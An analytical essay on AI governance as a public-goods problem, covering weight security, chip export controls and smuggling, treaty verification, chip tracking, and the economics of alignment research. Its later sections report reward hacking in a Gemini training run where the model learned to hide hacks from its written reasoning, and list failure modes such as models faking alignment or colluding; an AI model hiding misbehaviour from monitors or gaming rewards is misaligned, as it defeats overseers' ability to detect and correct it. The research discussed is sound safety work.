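Developers have a private reason to guard their weights, which are trade secrets, but developers would bear only part of the damage a theft could do.

Suppose theft is certain without any security, and each $100 million a developer spends halves the risk. If a theft would cost the developer $2 billion, it should spend $400 million, which leaves a risk of about 6%. A fifth $100 million would save it only $62.5 million in expected losses. If the theft would also do $18 billion of damage to outsiders, spending $700 million would minimize the total cost to everyone and bring the risk below 1%. A developer concerned only with its own losses has no reason to spend the extra $300 million.

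A developer's private reason to protect its model is probably weakest against the most capable thieves. A criminal who sold a stolen model, or a rival who used it to attract customers, would cost the developer revenue. An intelligence agency that secretly used the model for spying might cost the developer very little, yet SL4 and SL5 are meant to stop such agencies. Those levels are also the most expensive. RAND expected them to require real sacrifices of productivity and convenience, which companies in a close race would struggle to make.

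Developers have even less incentive to invest in misuse safeguards. An attack mostly harms strangers, while the developer pays to run the safeguards and annoys honest customers with needless refusals. If misusers can easily switch models, a careful developer may also suspect that its safeguards only send them to a competitor.

Several writers conclude that governments should intervene. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) calls on Washington to treat the security of frontier developers as a national responsibility instead of a private business decision. Thiergart suggests rewarding companies that reach a given security level, for example with cheaper power or exemptions from building regulations. The think tank IFP has published a proposal for a national sprint towards SL5.

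Under such a scheme, a government that paid for excellent security at its favourite company but left two comparable companies at SL3 would get little protection against state attackers for its money, as the example of the four developers shows. Rewards would do more good if they brought every developer of a dangerous model up to the same level.

### Can anyone keep a determined state out?

Sceptics reply that the money would be wasted because no company can stop a leading state. Past breaches give them some support. RAND lists American intelligence agencies, the Iranian nuclear programme, Google and Microsoft among the organisations that suffered serious breaches despite heavy spending on security. Some of its experts claimed that no system could ever do much to obstruct a top state's most important operations, though others thought that even SL3 measures would be enough to stop any attacker.

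RAND defines an SL5 system as one that "could plausibly be claimed" to stop most top-priority operations, so SL5 doesn't require perfect security. Even the most capable states run only a handful of these operations. Work on reaching SL5 has begun, and a first set of requirements, the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, came out in 2026. Thiergart thinks success is still possible, and that developers could at least make attacks much more expensive.

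Imperfect security is also worth more when it only has to last for months. Suppose five comparable developers each have a 50% chance per year of losing their weights. The chance that all five keep their weights secure for six and a half months, the time open-weight models need to catch up in cybersecurity, is 15%. If every developer cut its yearly risk to 10%, the chance would be 75%. If only one did, it would be 21%. The sceptics are right that a single well-guarded company can't prevent theft while its rivals are easy to rob, but this supports setting a common standard rather than giving up on security.

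### Could better security encourage racing?

Security may also make racing more attractive. A lead that nobody can steal is worth more, so companies and governments may take greater risks to get it. A country that could otherwise have kept up by spying might spend more on its own programme. No one has measured either effect, but both are plausible.

Harjas draws the opposite conclusion from the same facts. American developers often justify their speed by the need to stay ahead of China, but a stolen model would wipe out the lead and leave no time for safety. Harjas therefore sees no sense in building more advanced models until developers can protect them from theft. The race model of Armstrong and colleagues gives this some support, because a leader in that model cuts back on safety when a rival is close, and theft brings rivals closer.

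Thiergart adds that protection against sabotage is a reason to invest in security even if China has already caught up. Once AI does most AI research, a few weeks' delay could decide who leads, which would give each side a strong motive to sabotage the other. Companies also have a stronger commercial reason to prevent sabotage than to prevent harm to outsiders, because the victim of sabotage bears most of the loss itself.

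A company with a safe lead won't necessarily use it carefully, and might simply try to extend it. But strict security slows research, as does refusing to train a more capable model until the company can protect its weights. Better security was one aim of Anthropic's six-week delay.

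## Are compute controls only as strong as their weakest participant?

Training a frontier model, rather than copying someone else's, takes a very large number of specialised chips. Compute controls are rules on who may obtain or use these chips, together with ways of checking compliance. The most prominent are American export controls, which have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Compute controls depend on many companies and countries, but only some of what these participants do is a weakest-link problem.

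### The narrow points in the supply chain

Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the world's AI chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures them. TSMC uses lithography machines to print the circuits onto silicon with light. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced type, extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, and it also dominates the market for the older deep ultraviolet (DUV) type. Japan's Tokyo Electron makes other essential equipment. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States.

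Few companies hold these positions because each step requires expensive factories and years of know-how. ASML worked on EUV for about two decades before chipmakers could use it for mass production, and a newcomer would have to repeat much of that work before selling a machine.

Ownership of the finished chips is less concentrated. Epoch AI calculated that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

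### When one supplier can undo the control

If two companies make equally good machines, a buyer needs only one of them to sell. The restriction is then as strict as the laxer supplier, which is the weakest-link rule. But a chip factory needs many kinds of equipment, and lacking any one of them can stop production. Across different kinds of equipment the best-shot rule applies, because one effective refusal is enough. If each supplier's contribution is how strictly it refuses to sell, the strength of the control is roughly

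X = max(min(suppliers of input 1), min(suppliers of input 2), …)

Suppose a buyer needs two inputs, and each supplier's strictness is rated from 0 to 10. The first input has one supplier, rated 9, and the second has two, rated 8 and 3. The control has a strength of 9, and the supplier rated 3 doesn't weaken it because the buyer still needs the first input. If the first input's supplier relaxed to 2, the strength would fall to 3. A coalition therefore doesn't need every supplier in the chain, as long as it has all the suppliers of one input that the buyer can't replace.

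EUV machines are the clearest case. Only ASML sells them, and Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* that it has never shipped one to China. Somala and Bye (2026) explain in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* that without EUV machines, Huawei's manufacturing partner SMIC can't pack transistors onto a chip as densely as TSMC can. SMIC can still make less advanced chips with DUV machines, which are now the main subject of dispute.

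The Netherlands restricted exports of some DUV machines in 2023. An American bill, the MATCH Act, would cover more of them and tighten the rules on servicing machines already in China. If allies did not match the American restrictions within 150 days, the United States would apply its own controls to their equipment. The Dutch foreign ministry called such measures "unacceptable between partners". IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026) reports that up to $9 billion in sales is at risk, so the Netherlands has a reason to prefer a laxer rule than the United States does.

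Japan has required export licences for 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. The MATCH Act would put the same pressure on Japan as on the Netherlands. Controls on some machines would work only if both countries complied, because Japan's Nikon also makes DUV equipment and could replace part of what ASML stopped selling.

Taiwan added Huawei and SMIC in June 2025 to a list of companies that its exporters need a licence to supply. By then Huawei had obtained processor parts from TSMC through intermediaries, although TSMC's policy was not to sell to Huawei. A deceived supplier can therefore be a weak link. The American government tightened its own rules in November 2026, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that manufacturers now have fewer ways to show that an unvetted designer's chips are not meant for AI data centres.

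The United States has at times been the lax supplier. In January 2026 it began allowing sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China case by case. IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026) estimated that this could permit exports of up to a million chips. Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026) reports that Nvidia has since stopped selling H200s under these licences. A second bill, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales of the more powerful Blackwell chips for at least 18 months. A third, the Chip Security Act, would require companies to track exported chips. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) relays Politico's report that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee now supports the chip bills. In early December lawmakers planned to attach all three to the annual defence bill, but Congress had not passed them.

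### How many chips get through?

Chip smuggling is a summation problem because its effect depends on the total number of chips smuggled. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) lists cases that range from a student with six chips to employees of the server maker Super Micro, who allegedly diverted about 80,000. The student added six chips to China's stock but didn't give it the ability to make more. Sales of lithography machines can follow the weakest-link rule, because a factory can use one machine to make chips for years.

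The report estimates that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. An H100-equivalent is the computing power of one Nvidia H100, a chip released in 2022. The central estimate is about a third of China's total computing power but only about 3% of the world's.

Epoch AI estimated chip smuggling into China from both the export side and the Chinese side. On the export side, it added up cases from indictments and news investigations, which totaled nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents. It then lowered the figure for doubtful allegations and raised it for undetected smuggling, assuming that 10% to 80% of smuggling is detected, with a median of 25%. This gave a median estimate of about 530,000. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of black-market sellers (38 to 150 in 2024) by their yearly sales (about 200 to 12,000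 chips each). Adding an allowance for chips that bypass these sellers brought the estimate to about 700,000.

The agreement between the two figures is somewhat reassuring, but the detection rate is largely a guess, partly informed by figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud. Other estimates are similar. The think tank CNAS (2025) estimated that smugglers brought in about 140,000 chips in 2024 alone. An analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk, whose work Epoch AI cites, estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents through 2025. Both later estimates borrowed from the CNAS model, so the similarity is not independent confirmation.

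Two alleged schemes, at Super Micro and at the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed, account for almost 90% of the computing power in the export cases. Under summation, stopping one scheme of that size does more good than catching hundreds of small dealers, although large schemes may be easier to detect.

Leakage becomes more of a weakest-link problem if smugglers can switch routes, as misusers do when they move from one AI model to another. Suppose 60,000 chips a year leak through one country and 40,000 through others. If the first country blocks all 60,000 but smugglers send two thirds of the blocked chips through the others, total leakage falls only from 100,000 to 80,000. Smugglers probably can't reroute everything, because a new route takes time, contacts and front companies.

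### Enforcement along the way

Governments in the transit countries have mostly acted after the chips had left. Singapore charged three men with fraud in February 2025 over servers worth about $390 million. In July 2025 Malaysia began requiring permits to export American AI chips or ship them through its territory. In August 2026 Taiwanese prosecutors charged a group that included one Nvidia employee and two Super Micro employees with illegally exporting AI servers to China. ABC News' *Taiwan charges 9 over AI server exports to China* (2026) reports nine defendants, while Focus Taiwan's *8 indicted over illegal Nvidia server exports to China* (2026) reports eight.

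Inspections can fail. BISI's *AI Chip Smuggling* describes allegations that the people behind the Super Micro scheme sent servers through Taiwan and Malaysia, forged documents and used dummy equipment to pass audits. According to Epoch AI, Megaspeed had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

The American response to Megaspeed was also slow. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and that Nvidia stopped selling to the company in June 2025. In November 2026 the Treasury Secretary complained that Commerce had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to Megaspeed. President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary may have waited to avoid a quarrel with China. Singapore has investigated whether exporters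 made false declarations about servers that went to Malaysia.

The November 2026 rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers. Covering several countries at once should make rerouting harder. The rule also covers chips that Chinese companies rent abroad, which Epoch AI left out of its estimate because American law generally allowed such rentals. Exporters need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre that provides these companies with more computing power than roughly 760 H100s. This limit applies to the total across linked data centres, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the chips between connected buildings.

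### When enough chips allow a dangerous training run

Each extra chip is useful for running existing AI models because it can serve more users. Training a dangerous model is more like a threshold good in reverse, since there is no harm until somebody has gathered enough chips. Suppose a dangerous training run needs 100,000 H100-equivalents. Two shipments of 10,000 would be enough for a developer that started with 81,000, but would leave one that started with 20,000 far short.

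The total of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents is therefore a poor measure of this danger. One dealer told reporters that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips at a time. Such buyers would have to pool their chips or link their data centres for a large run, so a single well-funded buyer could be more dangerous than many small ones with more chips in total.

The danger also depends on whether the computing power needed to train a dangerous model stays fixed. If only the most advanced models are dangerous, a smuggler has to bring in more chips each year to keep up. Epoch AI found that the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If a fixed amount of computing power is enough, a smuggler will eventually accumulate enough chips, and better training methods will make that happen sooner. In that case, controls can delay a dangerous training run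 but are unlikely to prevent it permanently.

### Huawei's chips as a substitute

A country that makes its own chips has a supplier that no foreign government controls. Suppose the best foreign chips have a quality of 100 and Chinese ones 25. If every foreign supplier refuses to sell, China is left with 25, and one defector raises that to 100. Once Chinese chips reach 90, a defector raises the quality available to China by only 10. By then the chokepoint has mostly disappeared, and so has the weakest-link problem among foreign suppliers, because it hardly matters whether any of them joins the controls.

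China is still well short of that position. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, a quarter of Nvidia's output. Huawei's main chip for the year has about a seventh of the performance of Nvidia's B300. With fewer and weaker chips, Huawei would have about one twenty-fifth as much computing power to sell as Nvidia. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030.

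Huawei's campus at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, is one of the largest AI data centres in China. *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, Epoch AI, November 2026) estimates that it has about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Horinger runs about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 of its older 910B chips, which together equal about 81,000 H100s. That would have made it about as large as any AI data centre in the world in August 2024. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that it will grow to 141,000 H100-equivalents by early 2028.

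Chinese companies are using domestic AI chips. Shilov (2026) reports in *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply* that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese-made chips already run popular models and are beginning to train them. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* examines several claims, including one by the Chinese company Meituan that it trained a model with a trillion weights on 50,000 domestic chips. But Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable and poorly documented.

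Huawei's supply chain also has two bottlenecks, high-bandwidth memory and lithography. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's advantage in usable memory to shrink from 73 times Huawei's supply in 2026 to 11 times in 2028 as Chinese production grows. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply that year, its output would still be only about 11% of Nvidia's, because its chips would do less with each unit of memory. In lithography, Somala and Bye doubt that Chinese machines will replace the most advanced foreign ones before 2030. So a substitute for Nvidia's chips doesn't yet remove the need for ASML's machines or the technicians who service them.

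ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, argues that limits on sales will only push Chinese rivals to build their own tools faster. He has a commercial interest in saying so, but the mechanism is plausible. A ban can hold China back now and also give its toolmakers guaranteed customers. The chokepoint then won't last as long, so a ban is worthwhile only if somebody uses the delay well.

### Checking an agreement on training runs

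Suppose countries agreed not to train models above a certain size. A country that wanted to cheat would use the site where inspectors were least likely to notice. If inspectors had a 95% chance of detecting a secret run at one site, 90% at a second and 40% at a third, the cheater would choose the third, and better surveillance of the first would not make detection more likely. Finding undeclared sites is therefore close to a pure weakest-link problem.

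The size of a training run helps the inspectors. Few places have enough electricity and chips for a frontier run, so most countries could not host one even if they were careless. A cheater could divide the work among smaller sites, but inspectors would then need to find only one. If each of four sites has an independent 40% chance of being detected, the chance of finding at least one is 87%.

Horinger shows how much outsiders can learn from satellite images. Cottier and Bye counted the cooling units on its buildings and estimated how much heat they could remove, which indicates how much electricity the computers use. Water vapour above a cooling tower and blurred images of moving fans suggested which buildings were running. Their estimate of the site's computing capacity was still imprecise, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000 H100-equivalents. Horinger was a known site whose construction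 began with an official ceremony, so it is weak evidence that satellites would find a data centre someone was trying to hide.

Inspectors could also count chips from the factory onwards and trace any that were missing, but existing stocks make that difficult. Epoch AI's high and low estimates of smuggled compute differ by 1.3 million H100-equivalents, more than the capacity of Colossus 2. The five largest owners would be comparatively easy to monitor, but Epoch AI's figures imply that everyone else held about six million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025.

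A declared data centre could run a forbidden training job among permitted ones, so knowing where the chips are is not enough. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the American government can't know how China uses computing power without something like the identity checks that banks run on customers. Under the rule of November 2026, overseas data centres that serve companies in China and some other countries have to identify their end users. These checks are another possible weak link, since a cheater can look for the data centre that applies them least strictly.

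### Chips that report their location

Designing a reliable way to track chips is a best-shot task, because one good design could serve every chipmaker. The Chip Security Act would require a way of tracking advanced chips, and Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) describes the options as inspections, statements by companies, or signals from the chips. The dummy servers in the Super Micro case show why signals might be better than inspections.

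A signal's travel time can help locate a chip. If a trusted server sends a message and receives the chip's reply four milliseconds later, the chip is at most 600 kilometres away, because nothing travels faster than light. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't make it seem closer. The smuggler could still copy the secret code that identifies the chip and answer from another device, so the design also has to prevent anyone from extracting the code.

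The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible" in March 2026. Bill Foster, a congressman who supports the bill, says Nvidia representatives privately told him that the company could meet them. They put nothing in writing, so his account is not proof. But Faisal reports that Nvidia has since announced it will require some cloud companies outside the United States to use software that can track its chips for government audits. This makes it harder to believe that tracking is infeasible, at least with the simpler methods.

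Best-shot theory suggests that the actor with the largest stake should supply the design, but the company best placed to build it may lose sales if the design works. A government that wants the design could require it, as the bill would, or pay another team to develop it. Each chipmaker that installs the design then adds coverage in proportion to the number of chips it sells, but the millions of chips already in use may lack the necessary features. If the aim is to stop one secret training run, a large enough group of untracked chips anywhere remains a weak link.

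### Who benefits from the controls?

Export controls supply a public good only if they reduce a risk that everyone faces. The safety argument is that fewer developers could build dangerous systems, and that a secure American lead would leave time for caution. On this view, people in China benefit too, because an AI disaster could reach them wherever it started.

American officials mostly defend the controls in terms of national advantage. BIS, the Commerce Department bureau that runs them, wants to keep sensitive technology from threatening American national security (BIS, 2026). The chairman of the House committee on China said the new rule would help "protect America's lead in the AI race" (Select Committee on the CCP, *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting*, 2026). The think tank CFR warns that selling three million H200 chips to China in 2026 would help Chinese laboratories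 close the gap with American ones. A lead is a private good because one country can gain it only if another falls behind.

China's government has long accused the United States of stretching the idea of national security to hold back Chinese industry. The narrower Dutch objection is about who may set the rules for Dutch exports. The controls may still reduce shared risks, but both objections help explain why affected countries don't treat compliance as a contribution to their own safety.

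Both views can be partly right. Suppose controls reduce the chance of an AI catastrophe by 5 percentage points, and avoiding one is worth 8 units to both the United States and China. Each gains 0.4 units from the lower risk. If the controls also shift an advantage worth 1 unit from China to the United States, the United States gains 1.4 and China loses 0.6. China would come out ahead only if the controls reduced the risk by more than 12.5 percentage points. The dispute therefore depends largely on how much risk the controls remove, which nobody has measured well.

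Controls could also increase the risk by deepening hostility between the United States and China. In the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, competitors take more care when the gap in capability is wider, but greater hostility reduces that care. A limit on training runs that also bound American companies would give the United States less of an advantage, so China would have more reason to help enforce it.

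## Are interpretability and alignment research best-shot problems?

Compute controls mostly gain time, which somebody has to use to find out how to make powerful AI systems safe. Researchers in two fields work on this. Interpretability researchers study how a model computes its outputs, for example by looking for patterns of activity inside it that accompany honest or dishonest answers. Alignment researchers try to make models pursue the aims their developers intend. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which came out of a conference with more than 100 participants from 11 countries, notes that alignment work tends to concentrate on behaviour.

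A model might behave well only while someone is testing it, so its behaviour can be misleading. Anthropic's *Recommendations for Technical AI Safety Research Directions* says the company's researchers also want to know whether a model reaches its answers "for the right reason". Interpretability research is one way to find out, which is why much of it serves alignment.

Both fields look like best-shot problems because anyone can copy a method that one team has found. One example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, call it a default ingredient in many language models. Other developers didn't have to reinvent it, and other teams' failures to find something better haven't made it less effective.

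### Why one team is not enough

In Hirshleifer's missile example, each battery's contribution is known, but in research nobody knows beforehand which approach will work. If each team has a 20% chance of finding a reliable alignment method, the chance that at least one succeeds is 67% with five independent teams and 89% with ten. Funding extra teams therefore raises the chance of success, although each adds less than the one before.

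Only the best result counts once the research is done, but the chance of success beforehand depends on how many teams are working, regardless of who pays for them. Research funding therefore follows the summation rule. If a reliable method would be worth 50 times the cost of one team to the world as a whole, the world should pay for eleven teams. The eleventh adds 2.1 percentage points to the chance of success, which is worth slightly more than the team costs, while a twelfth would add too little to justify its cost.

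If five countries share the benefit equally, each gains only a fifth as much from success. A country that sees four teams already at work has no reason to pay for another. The five countries together therefore pay for four teams, and the chance of success is 59% instead of 91%.

### When every team makes the same mistake

These figures assume the teams succeed or fail independently. Suppose instead that they all rely on one idea, which has a 50% chance of being right. Each team has a 40% chance of success if the idea is right and no chance if it is wrong. A single team still succeeds 20% of the time, but adding teams helps much less.

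| Number of teams | Chance of success if the teams are independent | Chance of success if all rely on one idea |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 5 | 67% | 46% |
| 10 | 89% | 50% |
| 20 | 99% | 50% |

An eleventh team working on the same idea would add about a tenth of a percentage point to the overall chance of success, while a team with an unrelated idea and only a 5% chance of success would add 2.5 points.

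Dung and Mai examined how much alignment methods have in common in this respect. They judged seven methods against seven conditions that could make a method fail:

- Developers are unwilling or unable to bear the cost of the method.
- AI capabilities become extreme or jump suddenly.
- Models learn early in training to pretend that they share their developers' aims.
- AI systems collude with one another.
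- Training on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave much more widely.
- Judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- Models draw dangerous lessons from alignment training when they meet new situations.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that could make it fail |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate the answers | 5 |
| RLAIF | An AI rates the answers, following written principles | 6 |
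| Weak-to-strong generalisation | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model, which may learn to do better than the supervisor | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue and a person picks the winner | 5, with 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Researchers find and alter patterns inside the model that correspond to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits a hard task among weaker AIs, and the combined skill goes into training a stronger one | 2 |
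| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but does not pursue goals of its own | 1, with 2 unclear |

RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong generalisation are the cheapest methods to use, but they share almost all their weaknesses because they rely on the same way of training models. Debate and representation engineering complement each other, since the only weakness they share is that alignment training can teach a model dangerous lessons. Every method except Scientist AI has this weakness.

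The counts are Dung and Mai's judgements, and they call the analysis exploratory. A method with one likely weakness could be worse than a method with five unlikely ones. They also mention possible deception and collusion when discussing iterated amplification, but don't count these against it in their table. Still, the overlap among the three cheap methods seems hard to dispute, and it suggests the field has fewer independent attempts than the number of teams implies.

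Dung and Mai mainly consider applying several methods to one AI system, like layers of security along a single route. Ten layers that each fail 10% of the time would all fail at once only one time in ten billion if they were independent, but 10% of the time if they always failed together. A second method can therefore be useful even after somebody has found a better one. If the best method fails 1% of the time and the next best fails 10% of the time, using both cuts the failure rate to 0.1%, provided the failures are independent. This makes alignment research a better-shot problem rather than a pure best-shot one.

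### Results that build on one another

Research teams also learn from each other. Dung and Mai describe one group's finding that training models to write insecure code made them misbehave in many other areas. Other researchers then linked this behaviour to patterns inside the model that correspond to "evil" personas. Dung and Mai infer from both findings that representation engineering, which alters such patterns, could probably guard against the problem.

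Datasets, repeated experiments and reports of failed ideas also add to shared knowledge. This part of research follows the summation rule, so a team can contribute without making a breakthrough.

A full solution may also need several separate breakthroughs, in which case it would be incomplete until researchers had solved the hardest part. Suppose it needs three, and two teams work on each part, with a 50% chance of success per team. Each part then has a 75% chance of being solved, and the chance of solving all three is 42%. If all six teams work on the most fashionable part, the chance of a full solution is zero. Anthropic's list includes many research directions that the company would like to see progress in but lacks the capacity to pursue, so even a leading developer relies on others for some of the parts.

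### A known danger that developers failed to avoid

A discovery makes AI safer only if developers use it, and each developer has to do so itself. The treatment of models' written reasoning shows how making a discovery differs from using it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers can read it for signs of misbehaviour. But if training penalises a model for writing about misbehaviour, the model may learn to misbehave without writing about it.

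*Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), which Google published in October 2026, gives an example of a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and was not part of any production model. During training, signs of reward hacking (getting a high score through a trick instead of doing the task properly) increased by 26%, while words related to hacking became 61% less frequent. The share of hacks that the model did not mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

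In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty was probably the cause. One small run can't show how large the effect would be in other models. But other developers can learn the lesson with almost no effort and without repeating the mistake, which is how a best-shot good should work.

Other developers already knew of the danger and still trained against their models' reasoning by accident. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed the reasoning of Claude Mythos Preview to the reward signal in about 8% of training episodes. The same error affected two earlier models, one of which had already been affected by a separate, much smaller one. According to Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the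 consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, OpenAI built an automatic system to look for similar mistakes and found some in its past training runs. OpenAI concluded that they were unlikely to have done much harm.

Redwood Research guesses that many groups at Anthropic were building training environments in parallel, and that nobody was directly responsible for making sure they all avoided the error. If so, Anthropic had a weakest-link problem of its own. Redwood estimates that a couple of person-weeks would have been enough to develop a fairly reliable way to catch faulty environments before training. Checking 100 random samples would almost certainly have revealed an error that affected 8% of samples, but would have had at most a 1% chance of revealing the earlier error, which affected fewer than one in 10,000.

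Redwood Research also points out that Anthropic didn't rely much on reading the model's reasoning when it assessed the risks, so protecting that reasoning was not a top priority. Anthropic may carry out its more important precautions more reliably. Still, this precaution was easy to take, and it will be harder to get everyone to adopt one that slows a developer down or weakens its models.

Suppose that everyone can use the best method and that the least thorough developer determines the risk. Overall safety is then roughly

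X = max(q₁, …, qₘ) × min(a₁, …, aₙ)

If the best method from interpretability or alignment research prevents 90% of failures when applied properly, and the least thorough developer applies it properly half the time, that developer prevents 45% of failures. A perfect method would raise this to only 50%, but persuading the developer to apply the existing method properly 80% of the time would raise it to 72%. Where risks multiply, counting only the least thorough developer is too strict, but research still can't make up for poor adoption.

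### What adoption costs

Dung and Mai use the term "safety tax" for what developers give up to make a system safe, which is often performance. RLHF has a low safety tax because it also makes models more helpful to customers. Scientist AI and iterated amplification are among the techniques with the fewest weaknesses in the table, but they would have a much higher one. Dung and Mai argue that private companies are unlikely to accept that because they would risk falling behind.

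If a developer would refuse to use a good method because of its cost, making the method cheaper can help more than making it better. This is also a job for researchers, and one team's success could lower the cost for everyone. Such a best-shot contribution would make the weakest-link stage easier. Raising every developer's willingness to pay is a political task, which Dung and Mai consider crucial.

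### Machine-checked proofs for 123 libraries

Blomquist and colleagues gave formal verification as an example of a best-shot good. An October 2026 project by Anthropic and the company Theorem tests this. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries, which are collections of code that other programs reuse. Such work used to take experts years, and verifying the core of one operating system, seL4, took 20 person-years.

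One proof is enough for everyone who uses the same version of a library. A computer can check it, so users don't have to trust the AI that wrote it. A proof of a single property is therefore close to a pure best-shot good. The benefits add up across libraries, since verifying a 124th would protect more programs. But a program that uses ten libraries may still be vulnerable if only nine of them have proofs.

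According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover only 239 specified entry points and inputs under 64 megabytes, in a simplified model of a Linux computer with a RISC-V chip. Most laptops and phones use other chips, so their versions of the code would need separate proofs. Claude also found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The fixes can help users of other chips too, but only once those users install them.

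None of these proofs concerns the behaviour of an AI model. Dung and Mai note that neural networks, the kind of program behind today's leading models, are difficult to prove safe mathematically because they are so complex. The project supports the best-shot label for ordinary software, including the software that surrounds AI models, but it doesn't yet show that one team could prove a model safe for everyone.

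*Claude Writes 180 Million Lines of Proofs* (Smith, 2026) shows how AI can change the supply of safety research. When a model can write the proofs, the amount of verification depends less on a few rare experts and more on computing power and access to a capable model. Another organisation with both could take on the next hundred libraries, so verification is becoming more of a summation problem.

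### Who is best placed to do the research?

Under the best-shot rule, the natural provider is the actor with the highest ratio of value to cost. Frontier developers have low costs for much of this work because they have the most capable models, many chips, and AI agents that can carry out research tasks. They can also study the inner workings of closed models, which outsiders usually can't. Dung and Mai think these developers are well placed to find out whether debate can be combined with normal training. For methods with a high safety tax, Dung and Mai see more promise in well-funded public projects, which don't face the same competition.

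Developers also have private reasons to invest. Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) point out in *Safeguarding the safeguards* that a model that does what its developer intends is more useful as well as less dangerous. But a model can be useful without being safe. OpenAI first trained GPT-4 to be as helpful as possible and only later to be harmless. A tester of the early version said it tried to satisfy every request and suggested assassinating leading AI researchers when he posed as an anti-AI radical. Much of the benefit of harmlessness goes to people other than the customers who pay for the model's helpfulness.

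Guest and colleagues therefore advise governments and charities to support work that greatly reduces large-scale risks but adds little to a product's usefulness. If a government or charity funds research that a company would have done anyway, the company may spend its own money on something else. In the example with five countries, a donated team would likewise leave the total at four, because the countries would then pay for only three.

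Competition can weaken developers' private reasons to do safety research. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that a race gives companies an incentive to move people and AI systems from safety research to capabilities. A race also leaves less time to use each generation of AI for safety research. If development goes twice as fast, each generation is available for half as long. If the share of its work devoted to safety also falls from 20% to 10%, each generation does a quarter as much safety research. The actor that can do this research at the lowest cost may then do much less of it than it could.

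Developers' public plans are an imperfect guide to what research they will do. Cheng noted in late 2026 that Anthropic's roadmap of its highest-priority safety goals contained no goal for alignment, although the company has a research team devoted to the subject. This matters because a government deciding whether to fund more teams needs to know how many are already at work, and on which ideas.

### Safety research that makes AI more capable

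Sharing is harder when a safety method also improves a model's abilities. Blomquist and colleagues call this the "safety-capability paradox". They think developers can separate capability research from some safety work, including shutdown mechanisms, incident response plans and tools that detect harmful content. They consider alignment research and methods for supervising very capable AI much harder to separate. Better interpretability could help people oversee a model but also help them build more sophisticated and riskier applications.

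The paradox affects the supply of a method and its spread in opposite ways. A method that improves products needs little public money, and developers have good reason to adopt it, but its inventor has good reason to keep it secret. Sharing a method that only reduces risk gives away no competitive advantage, but fewer companies will want to pay for it or use it. RLHF was both useful and widely available, so it may be an unusually favourable example of the best-shot rule.

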